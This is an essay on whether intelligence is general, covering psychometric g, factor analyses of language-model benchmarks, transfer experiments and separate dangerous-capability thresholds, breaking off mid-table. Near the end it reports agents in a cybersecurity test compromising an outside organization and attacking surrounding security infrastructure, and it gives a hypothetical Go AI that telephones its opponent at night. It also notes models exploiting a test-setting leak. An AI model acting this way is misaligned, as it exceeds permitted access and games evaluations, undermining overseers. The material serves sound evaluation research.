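A large general factor doesn't mean there is only one ability. If two verbal tests correlate at 0.8, two spatial tests also correlate at 0.8, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.2, the general factor accounts for 55 percent of the variance. But another 35 percent comes from the difference between verbal and spatial ability, which the general factor doesn't capture. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer argued in Cato Unbound (2007) that tests with entirely positive correlations may still need any number of dimensions to describe them.

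### Thomson's many small abilities

A single factor can describe the scores well without corresponding to a single ability. In the 1910s, another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that Spearman's pattern could arise from many small abilities that are independent of each other.

Suppose the mind contains 1,000 of these abilities, all equally important, and each test uses a random half of them. A person's score is the sum of her strengths in those 500 abilities. Any two tests have about 250 abilities in common, which is half of what determines each score, so the tests correlate at about 0.5 even though no single ability contributes to every test.

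The tests can also differ in how much they draw on. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, gives the general result. If one test uses a share *p* of the abilities and another uses a share *q*, their expected correlation is

r = pqN ÷ √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

where N is the number of abilities. A test that uses 81 percent of the abilities and one that uses 64 percent should correlate at √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. This is exactly what Spearman's theory predicted for French and mathematics in the earlier example, so nobody could tell from that correlation which theory was true.

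Shalizi simulated a version of the model. He invented eleven tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities, including 500 that more than one test could use, and generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people. One factor described 48 percent of the variance, and a standard statistical check gave no sign that a second was necessary. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new tests, one factor described 29 percent on average. Shalizi doesn't believe that minds work like this, but his simulation shows that the results people cite as evidence for a single common cause can appear without one.

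Tredoux defends Spearman. He argues that an ability that can contribute to any test at all is already a small piece of general ability, and that the shares *p* and *q* are Spearman's loadings (the 0.9 and 0.8 above) in another form. He also thinks that hard problems require carrying out many steps in the right order, which is different from using more abilities at once. In a LessWrong discussion with the same title as Shalizi's essay, *g, a Statistical Myth*, one contributor objects that Shalizi offers no believable account of thinking that fits the data without something like *g*. These are fair complaints about Thomson's model as a theory of the mind. Shalizi himself points out that real intelligence tests fail the check for a single factor that his simulated tests passed, so the model's results are cleaner than real ones. But the model doesn't have to be true to show that correlations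 alone can't establish a single general ability.

If there is one general ability and a teacher can improve it, her pupils should get better at everything. If Thomson is right, practice that strengthens a few small abilities will help only with tasks that use them. To decide between the two theories, she would have to train pupils in one subject and then test them in others, because Spearman's correlations don't measure the effects of training.

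### Populations, individuals and Gardner's intelligences

A factor describes how the members of a population differ. Shalizi took ten measurements of many car models, including price, weight, length and horsepower, and extracted a leading factor that roughly separates big cars from small ones. This factor is a useful summary, but it isn't a physical part of any car. If everyone were an exact copy of one person, nobody's scores would differ and there would be no general factor, although each copy could still be excellent at both French and mathematics. So a person's *g* measures where she stands among other people, and we need further evidence to say that some part or process in her mind produced her scores.

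Howard Gardner rejected the idea of one intelligence more completely. In 1983 he proposed that people have several, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily intelligence, and the ability to understand others and oneself. He based this partly on savants and prodigies, and on patients who lose one ability through brain damage but keep the others.

This is good evidence that abilities have separate parts, but separate parts can still correlate across a population. Injury can destroy a lung and spare a kidney, yet people with healthy lungs are more likely than average to have healthy kidneys. Gardner did not produce a set of tests showing that his intelligences vary independently, and tests of verbal, mathematical and spatial ability, which cover three of them, correlate positively. His view is easier to defend for musical and bodily skill, though some psychologists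 would disagree with his terminology and call those talents rather than intelligences.

### Why humans are better than chimpanzees at so much

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks *g* is mostly the wrong place to look for general intelligence. He compares researchers who study *g* to someone who wants to build the first airplane and starts by measuring which pigeons fly slightly better than others, when it would be more useful to ask how birds stay in the air at all. For intelligence, the corresponding question is why humans can learn so many more things than chimpanzees.

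Like Hassabis, Yudkowsky points to things people can do that evolution did not prepare them for, such as building ships, forging metal and landing probes on Mars. He infers that tasks which look unrelated must share many sub-problems, and that human brains are better at solving these than other species' brains. A smith and a sword fighter, for example, both have to correct their movements as they go and arrange small actions into longer plans. If the tasks shared no mental work, it would be a strange coincidence for one species to be better at all of them. Yudkowsky leaves open how many differences between the brains are responsible, and he regards *g* as only weak additional evidence.

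The argument is better than an argument from test scores, because it starts from a very large difference and gives a possible reason for it. But much of our range may instead come from what we learn from each other, since a human who grew up without language or teachers would not build a rocket. Yudkowsky could reply that learning from others is a widely useful competence. This seems right, but the shared sub-problems would then be less like reasoning and more like imitation and communication, and we couldn't assume that a machine that reasons well can solve them.

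How much two tasks share also varies. Yudkowsky imagines someone who proposes to make AI safe by building a system that knows how to do good things but not bad ones. He compares this to asking for a system that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Driving is almost the same whatever the car's color, so the system could already drive red cars unless its makers specifically prevented it. At the other extreme, he imagines someone who thinks even tic-tac-toe requires an intelligence that can do everything a human can. That is also wrong, and some people made a similar mistake when they predicted that Go would require general AI. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go and could do nothing else.

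The method behind AlphaGo also worked for chess and Atari video games, as *If Anyone Builds It* observes. AlphaGo's victory at Go was therefore some evidence that the method would work for other games, but no evidence that AlphaGo itself could play them.

Most disputes concern cases between these extremes, such as whether a superb engineer must also be close to understanding human psychology. The chimpanzee comparison gives some reason to expect more overlap than we can see, since what smithing and sword fighting have in common isn't obvious either. But we can't use it to work out how much any particular pair of tasks has in common.

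### What "general" means for animals

A dispute about animals shows how easily people confuse these arguments. *The evolution of general intelligence*, by Judith Burkart and colleagues (2017), examined whether non-human animals have general intelligence and how it might have evolved. The journal published it with 28 commentaries. In one of them, *Domains of generality*, Buskell (2017) objected that the paper's notion of general intelligence could mean several non-equivalent things, and that we need to clarify it before we can judge an explanation of how it evolved. The title of another, "An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence", is essentially Thomson's objection.

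There are at least three claims to distinguish here. The first is that individuals of the same species who do well on one task tend to do well on others, for which Krakauer cites evidence in mice. The second is that a species that is good at one task tends to be good at many. Researchers sometimes write *G* for this and keep *g* for individuals. The third is that some mental process within each animal, such as working memory, serves many domains.

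Each of these claims can be true without the others. If all mice had exactly the same excellent memory, it could help every mouse with many tasks but would not explain why some did better than others. If half the mice had a parasite that made them sluggish, those mice would do worse at everything, and a general factor would appear even if the tasks used entirely different mental processes. Yudkowsky's argument infers something about the processes inside each human from a difference between species. Scores that show only how individual humans differ could neither establish nor refute it.

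### One dimension in the scores of language models

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat each language model like a person and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) like an intelligence test. The early results disagreed. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks across 29 models, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports. They described the scores with three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. A year later, Ilić and Gignac used 12 benchmarks and 591 models and attributed about 66 percent of the variance to one general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this disagreement as a sign that such studies have not yet met the conditions for finding the real structure of abilities, such as a sufficiently diverse set of tests.

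Later analyses also find one dominant dimension. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used published scores for many models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research institute Epoch AI analyzed the benchmarks behind its own index of AI capabilities. Krakauer analyzed fewer models but tracked how the pattern changed over time.

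| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023, from a set of 39 | about 50% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. With five unrelated benchmarks, the main dimension would still capture at least 20 percent, but with ten it might capture only 10 percent. Krakauer's five benchmarks also resemble each other, since they all consist of written questions about knowledge, mathematics, science or programming. Epoch AI included tests that involved videos, a factory-building game and using a computer, so it isn't surprising that one dimension captured less. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

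In another analysis, Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. So a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a benchmark from another category almost as well as its rank on one from the same category.

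Part of this agreement arises because newer models do better than older ones at nearly everything. Similarly, in a school with pupils from five to fifteen, the taller ones know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from the scores, the share of variance on the main dimension fell from 90 to 77 percent. That still leaves a strong general factor, but the adjustment doesn't remove every shared cause. Large models generally do better across domains than small ones released in the same month, and many models have learned from much the same text. With only 19 models, the exact figures are uncertain, and Krakauer calls his results provisional.

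He also thinks that specialization is hidden beneath the general factor, because most correlations become negative once he removes it. The average is then −0.24. But removing the factor would by itself give an average of about −0.25. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its expected level on some benchmarks must be below it on others. More interestingly, two pairs of benchmarks remain positively correlated: competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and school mathematics with programming (0.53). *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found leftover links of this kind. For example, scores on a broad exam and a school mathematics test were more similar than the general factor predicted, probably because the exam contains some mathematics.

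Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations for the main dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want many of them, so developers work on them all. Suppose a rich company pays for training in law, chemistry and coding, while a poor company can't afford any of it. The rich company's model will score higher in all three fields, so the scores will be correlated even if training in one field never helps with another. The contingent explanation is a more extreme possibility than Thomson's, because the tasks needn't share even small abilities.

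Epoch AI sees weak evidence for the contingent world in the second dimension of its data. Models that score high on it are good at tasks that require a series of actions on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, hence the word "Claudiness" in the title. Their developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding agents, but this did not make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, the dimension was only borderline significant, and a company's models can have particular strengths in either world.

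Haznitrama and colleagues provide some evidence for Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about giving IQ tests to machines. Raven's matrices, in which people complete a pattern of shapes, are a classic test of abstract reasoning in humans. Across up to ten language models, scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with average scores on the standard benchmarks. The sample is tiny, and it left out weak older models, which tends to reduce correlations. But the models also differed from people in which puzzles they got right. People solved 81 percent of the picture puzzles and about 44 percent of a version written in symbols, while the models generally did better with the symbols.

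### Training in one domain and testing in another

Correlations across models can't show whether learning one thing helps a model with another. To find out, researchers have to train a single model in one domain and see what else improves, as a teacher would with a student to decide between Spearman's and Thomson's theories.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model. They trained four copies, each on about 5,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems were about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on tests in each of the four domains.

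| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The logic copy learned to solve 98 percent of the knights-and-knaves problems but barely improved on the puzzles, although many of them also require logical reasoning. Yet it improved at mathematics nearly as much as the copy that had practiced mathematics.

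Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's original training had already included a lot of mathematics, so practice on almost any kind of problem helped it use what it had learned. The knights and knaves puzzles are unlikely to have taught it algebra. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a comparison of six domains. Training in other domains helped with easier tests of mathematics and coding but much less with harder ones, as we would expect if training mainly brought out existing knowledge.

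A model can also score higher by learning how to present its answers. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, and its score on a separate mathematics test rose from 13 percent to 65 percent. They acknowledge that part of this increase came from the model learning to give answers in the expected format, which it often failed to do before training.

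Something similar may explain some of the science gains in Yang and colleagues' table. Their science test, GPQA, normally offers four choices per question, so guessing should score 25 percent. All four copies started at around 10 percent, which suggests that many of their answers didn't count. The copies that practiced mathematics and logic reached only 20 and 22 percent. They may have learned to give an answer the scoring program could read, without learning any science. The copy that practiced puzzles reached 29 percent, which is more promising but not far above guessing.

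Learning one thing can also make a model worse at another. A copy trained on science scored 38 percent on the science test, but only 25 percent after further training on mathematics. A copy trained on mathematics first and then science scored 41 percent. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics raised a model's puzzle score from 9 percent to between 21 and 24 percent, depending on the data, but in one run its coding score fell from 67 to 30 percent. The gain on puzzles is much larger than in Yang and colleagues' experiment, so transfer from mathematics to puzzles must depend heavily on which puzzles, models and training methods researchers use.

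These experiments fit Thomson's picture better than Spearman's, because practice helped with some tasks and not others. However, they cover only a short final stage of training. The original training on enormous amounts of text may have produced much broader transfer, which experiments that start after it can't detect. A model as small as Qwen3-4B-Base may also transfer less, or differently, than the largest systems.

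### What to expect after one success

A person's success in one domain justifies a moderate prediction about others. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5 and scores on both follow a bell curve. If a woman scores two standard deviations above average on one test (better than about 98 percent of people), her expected score on the other is one standard deviation above average. She has about an 88 percent chance of beating the average there, but she could easily be unremarkable. The prediction doesn't depend on whether Spearman or Thomson was right about the cause of the correlation. It requires that she resembles the people whose scores produced the correlation, and it fails if someone coached her for the first test. The prediction is also weaker for activities that have less in common with the rest. In Spearman's data, musical pitch had less in common with the other measures than classics did.

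Whether an AI system's competence in one domain predicts competence in others depends on the kind of system. If a program trained only on Go wins at Go, we have no reason to expect that it can write a letter. A general-purpose language model that wins a mathematics contest will probably also do well on standard tests of science and coding, since models that rank high on one benchmark usually rank high on others. This prediction is less reliable when we compare only the best recent models, whose scores are closer together. It is also less reliable if the model has just had intensive training in mathematics, which can leave its other abilities unchanged or even damage them.

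We should be much more cautious about predicting competence on tasks unlike those developers train and test their models on. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model could have been trained for, and checking whether scores on it also follow the main dimension. This would be a good way to distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, but outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for it.

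The evidence therefore gives little support to the premise that a system able to solve unforeseen problems of one kind can solve those of every kind. Humans come closest to doing so, and Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees offers a plausible reason why. But even in humans the correlations between abilities are far from perfect, and Chollet's warning about chess machines applies to other competences too. When a language model solves an Olympiad problem, it is reasonable to bet that it can also write a decent computer program, but we would still have to test whether it can follow the moving pieces in a picture.

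## Assessing AI systems one domain at a time

The domain-by-domain view recommends that an assessor who has to test each competence anyway report the results separately, without adding a verdict on the system's generality. Its supporters can agree that some systems are broader than others, but they doubt that such a verdict, whether made before or after the tests, would add any reliable information to the separate results.

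### Many dimensions and no correct weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel provide a philosophical basis for assessing AI systems one domain at a time. They think intelligence has a very large number of dimensions, because a system may be strong with one kind of goal in one kind of environment and weak with another.

They imagine an assessor trying to reduce a system's performance across many tasks to one number. She lists the types of task, decides how much each should count, tests the system on all of them, and picks a formula to combine the results. Her scoring model, Model X, might give the system 3.56. But there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different score, and nothing makes one of them correct. For example, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex visual processing, but there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles.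 Leaving vision out would ignore a large part of human cognition, but if the assessor includes it, she has to decide how much weight to give it relative to the puzzles.

The argument shows that a precise overall score is partly arbitrary, but some overall comparisons still hold. A system that beats another in every domain anyone would list ranks higher whatever the weights are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something close to this, since they agree that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Overall comparison becomes difficult when each system is better at something, which they expect to be normal when we compare AI with people. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in unfamiliar ways.

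### What a bizarre mistake proves

If there is no single scale of intelligence, one ridiculous mistake cannot show that a system ranks low in intelligence overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with adversarial images, which are pictures altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) gets them wrong. A person sees a strawberry, for example, but the program labels it a toy poodle. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that classifiers never grasp what they are labeling. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it.

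Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered another explanation in 2019. In one experiment, they altered pictures so that a classifier would mistake, say, dogs for cats, and then labeled each picture with the mistaken answer. People would see dogs labeled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures, and it labeled ordinary pictures fairly well. It could have learned this only from the alterations, so they must contain patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs, although people don't see them.

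Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that the classifiers were responding consistently to something real, but using a different method from ours. We should therefore expect them to make different mistakes. People also misjudge some things, such as the lengths of two equal lines in an optical illusion, and nobody infers from this that humans lack general intelligence.

However, someone who falls for an illusion can measure the lines with a ruler and stop trusting her eyes, whereas a simple image classifier has no second way of checking. A defender of the inseparability claim could say that this is the difference between intelligence and skill. Someone who favours domain-by-domain assessment can reply that measuring and correcting oneself are further competences, which an assessor can also test.

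The conclusion also applies only to a few isolated mistakes, since failures across many unrelated tasks would be good evidence of narrowness. Even one kind of mistake may matter a great deal within its domain. An engineer who needs software to read road signs should worry about mistakes on altered pictures, whatever they show about intelligence.

The same reasoning applies to impressive successes, so a high IQ score does not establish that a language model has general intelligence. When a person performs one sophisticated task, we can reasonably assume that she could perform many others. The blog post *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that we cannot assume this about a machine. The correlations among language models' benchmark scores suggest that he is slightly too strict, at least for tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

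### Failing a test and lacking the competence

Even within one domain, a system can fail a test despite having the competence being tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, as if surprised. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Competence in this sense is broader than reliable success under normal conditions, because it includes knowledge that those conditions may never bring out.

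Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to be "species-fair", as psychologists try to make comparisons between people and chimpanzees. He discusses patterns of visual noise that image classifiers confidently label as familiar objects. One such pattern looks to a person like gray bars on a swirling background, but the classifier labels it a crossword puzzle. The classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "gray bars". Zhou and Firestone put people under a similar restriction by offering them "crossword puzzle" alongside labels drawn at random. People then chose the classifier's label more often than chance would predict, so some of the apparent strangeness came from the way researchers had asked the question.

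A fair comparison can also confirm that a difference is real. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes were touching, or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when they had to say whether two shapes were the same. The list of labels could not explain this failure, because people and machines had the same two options, and the researchers had also ruled out sharper human eyesight. Firestone therefore treats the failure as deep. The networks are old, but assessors can still use his method of ruling out superficial explanations one at a time.

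Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend the distinction to language models. They argue that researchers often suspect a model has succeeded without the relevant competence, but seldom consider that it may have failed despite having it. This can happen when a test also demands some other ability. For example, a model may answer badly when asked whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English. The same model often does better when researchers just check which sentence it assigns a higher probability, since this doesn't require an explicit judgment about grammar.

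A model may also fail because it had too little computation. In one test, an experimental model that could repeat its internal processing had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks into jars and "had to get larger jars" because something was too big. It favored "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. A model may fail too because one process interferes with another. For example, answers a network memorized earlier can interfere with a general method it has since learned for a kind of arithmetic.

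An assessor can excuse a system's failure in many ways, and needs to know when to stop. In one kind of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE and the test-taker has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the order of the alphabet was scrambled, and took this as evidence that the models had no general competence at analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

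Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure came from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from other parts. The principle is reasonable but hard to apply here. If finding the analogy in an unfamiliar alphabet consists largely of counting, then counting is part of the competence rather than an obstacle to it.

The purpose of an assessment often helps decide whether to count the failure. Someone who will use the model without the code tool should count it, because she will get the same bad answers. Someone worried about criminals misusing the model should test it with the tool, because criminals will use the tool. Assessors should also be careful about the human standard. Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics often score machines against an inflated idea of human competence, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation".

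### Separate thresholds for dangerous domains

AI companies already judge a model separately in domains where it could do serious harm. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

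A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches this level if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

Assessing an AI system in a single domain takes a lot of work. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that some of these flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and broke in using a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another test from flaws that became public only after the model's knowledge cutoff. Its experts also had Astra attack a real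 browser without giving it any ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

Irregular, an outside company, found a similar improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The tests did not all agree, so someone still had to judge how much weight to give each one.

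In biology, the results were very different. OpenAI had used the two tests in this table to look for signs of Critical competence.

| Biology test | Level that would suggest Critical | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding which proteins will bind to a target | 30% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA that beats an existing program's designs | 90% | 13.7% | 11.27% |

Astra was much better than its predecessor at attacking computers and slightly worse on both of these tests, a difference that a single score would have hidden. The two lower results are not enough to conclude that Astra is weak at biology, because it also got the highest score that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had recorded on a virology test. On another SecureBio test, Astra did worse than its predecessor.

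The protein result also looks like one of Firestone's cases. Each question offered five candidates, exactly one of which would bind, but the model was not told how many to choose. With that information, it could have picked one at random and been right 20 percent of the time. A score of zero may therefore partly reflect uncertainty about how many answers to give. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred the number from a name in the test's settings that included "single_true". OpenAI has now retired the test, partly because of this leak.

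Anthropic also divides risks into separate thresholds. Its CB-1 threshold concerns making chemical or biological weapons of known kinds. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's public evidence on a later model, describes CB-2 as concerning novel weapons, and specifically whether the model could replace the very specialized experts that a well-resourced team would need. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. More recently, Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

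Verdicts like these are useful because each one informs a decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in domains such as biology and cybersecurity. No one could have decided where to put those safeguards knowing only that the model was "general".

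Companies still compare models overall, however. Anthropic judged the risk that Opus 5 would pursue aims of its own partly by claiming that the model was "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, whose risk it had already assessed. Companies' practice therefore supports assessing particular dangers separately, but not the claim that overall comparisons are never useful.

### Whether a complete list leaves anything out

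*Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?*, an essay on an online forum, asks whether "generality" would still name anything if assessors had a threshold for every domain that anyone cares about. It proposes a subtraction test, in which we imagine having every specific competence that AGI promises, but spread over separate, narrow models, and consider whether we would lose anything of value. The essay suggests that we would not, because it sees the usual arguments for generality as arguments for adaptability, for transfer, or for solving many problems, and it counts each of these as a specific competence or a set of them.

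But adaptability and transfer don't belong on that list. The ability to adapt to new tasks is most of what people mean by generality, so including it reintroduces generality under another name. Leaving it out does lose something, because none of the narrow models can help with a new kind of task.

The essay gives an example of two systems. System A has 1,000 separate skills and no transfer between them. System B has only 100 skills, but each extends to slightly different domains. Which system is more valuable depends on whether B can keep using each new domain to reach the next.

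Suppose, using invented numbers, that each domain B has mastered lets it master one new domain per round. B then grows from 100 domains to 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, overtaking A in the fourth round. Now suppose instead that B always succeeds at its original skills but loses a tenth of its remaining success rate with each step away from them. Seven steps away, it succeeds less than half the time. An assessor could find out which description is closer to the truth by testing B at increasing distances from its original skills. She would be testing particular tasks, in keeping with the domain-by-domain view, but also measuring something very like generality.

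Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the concept of general intelligence. In an October 2025 post quoted in *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, she compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. She calls it an "outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real" and thinks a richer scientific account can better explain what it was meant to explain. According to the essay, she argues that scientists now divide intelligence into many competences that can occur in different combinations, and that AI researchers should study the competences that interest them.

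Chemists dropped phlogiston because oxygen explained burning better. To drop general intelligence for the same reason, we would need to show how separate competences explain facts such as why humans can learn so much more than chimpanzees, and a list of competences doesn't yet do that. Vallor may well be right that such an explanation will come, and it might involve many small differences and no central ability. In the meantime, "general" can still describe how widely a creature succeeds, even if it doesn't explain the success.

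*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* accepts much of her argument but defends AGI as the name of a kind of product, comparing it to the word processor. Working with words involves many different tasks. Typewriters could already do some of them, and people are still paid to do others. Yet we know what a word processor is, and it transformed offices without doing everything a secretary did in the 1960s. Similarly, AGI might be a machine that handles enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone. This account makes sense of AGI as a product without reviving it as a scientific concept, but it leaves open how many tasks are enough.

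The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI could take the form of many specialized services rather than a single machine. One service might translate documents while another designs circuits, and others would develop a new specialist service whenever a new kind of task came up. The collection could then cover as wide a range of tasks as an AGI, even though each service had limited tasks.

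Drexler's proposal does better on the subtraction test than a fixed set of narrow models because it keeps the ability to adapt, which now belongs to the development process. But an assessor who examines one service at a time could correctly describe each as narrow and still miss the breadth of the collection. She has to decide what counts as the system before deciding which domains to test it in.

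### Four difficulties for separate assessment

Domains have no natural boundaries, so whoever draws them can influence the result. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of something like this. He points out that the company changed how it describes the threat posed by novel biological and chemical weapons. The test had been whether a model could significantly help attackers, and it became whether the model could substitute for scarce, world-leading human experts. He says the new threshold is strictly harder for a model to reach, and that the change therefore weakens the company's safety policy.

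The reply is that the boundary an assessor chooses has to suit her purpose but doesn't have to be a natural one. She should state it before she sees the results, then check whether a slightly different boundary would change the verdict. It might for Astra in biology, since the model looks weak on protein binding and strong on virology, so she should report the two separately. Anyone who wants an overall score has the same problem, because they also need a list of domains. The reply is convincing about boundaries in general, but a company that sets the thresholds for its own products still has a conflict of interest. Outsiders would have to set the thresholds or at least review them.

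A system may also need to use knowledge from several domains at once. Yudkowsky compares AlphaGo, which searches only the legal moves of Go for a way to win, with a general AI that has the same goal. The general AI might learn that its opponent is human, that people play worse when they are tired, and that some internet services can place telephone calls. So it telephones the opponent in the middle of the night. The plan depends on understanding people, sleep and telephones, and on seeing how they relate to Go. An assessor could not tell from high scores in each domain whether the system would make these connections, and an assessor testing its Go would probably look only at the game and could miss the plan.

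Something a little like this has happened. OpenAI reports that agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym compromised an outside organization's systems. OpenAI later used the test's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing what it was asked. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of the simulated tests, and Astra never did. This case is less dramatic than the telephone call because the shortcuts still belonged to computer security, but an assessor who looked only at scores on the assigned tasks would have missed them.

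She can address this difficulty by testing combinations directly. The second condition for OpenAI's Critical level partly does this already, because it concerns a complete attack rather than the separate skills involved. But there are too many combinations to test them all. Twenty domains form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the most worrying combination may be one that nobody thought of. So she will also need open-ended trials in which the system chooses how to reach a goal. These trials still test particular tasks, but they no longer assess one domain at a time.

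Unforeseen tasks are harder to assess, because nobody can write a test for a task that nobody has imagined. *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* considers such tasks as a reason for wanting generality, but argues that we want adaptability, which may be something else. It argues that bacteria are the most adaptable biological systems we know but not the most general. The example is weaker than it sounds, since bacteria adapt mainly as populations, through mutation and selection over many generations, whereas an office assistant given a new kind of request would have to adapt individually and quickly.

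A better reply is that calling a system general doesn't test it on unforeseen tasks either. It is only a prediction based on the tasks already tested. Assessors can improve such predictions by keeping some tasks secret or using very recent ones, as OpenAI did with the newly disclosed flaws. But those were new examples of a familiar kind of task, and success with them is weaker evidence about new kinds. People who release an AI system have to act on some expectation of how it will handle untried tasks. The domain-by-domain view is too strict if it rules out estimating this, and more reasonable if it allows estimates that aren't presented as test results.

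Finally, separate scores can miss the ability to learn. Suppose two systems have the same score in every domain today, but one could master an unfamiliar accounting program from its manual in an afternoon and the other never could. An evaluator could test learning too, by giving both systems the manual and scoring them at the end of the afternoon. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow this because they don't require a system to succeed at a task on its first try.

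An assessor can include in a system's profile how quickly it learns in each domain, which helps her judge how long the other scores will stay accurate. If a system can learn chemistry in a week, its low score in chemistry will be accurate for only about a week, and she may need to add safeguards before the score rises. If it learns chemistry slowly but programming quickly, she will have to repeat the programming tests more often.

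## Turning a profile of competences into one score

A profile with separate scores for chemistry, programming and other domains is enough for many decisions. But saying that one system is more general than another, or that a system is general enough, requires an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the scores into one number or verdict. These rules differ mainly in how far they let strength in one domain make up for weakness in another.

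Suppose three systems take tests in ten domains, with scores from 0 to 100.

| System | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 in all ten | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Q | 100 in five, 0 in five | 50 | 0 | 0 |
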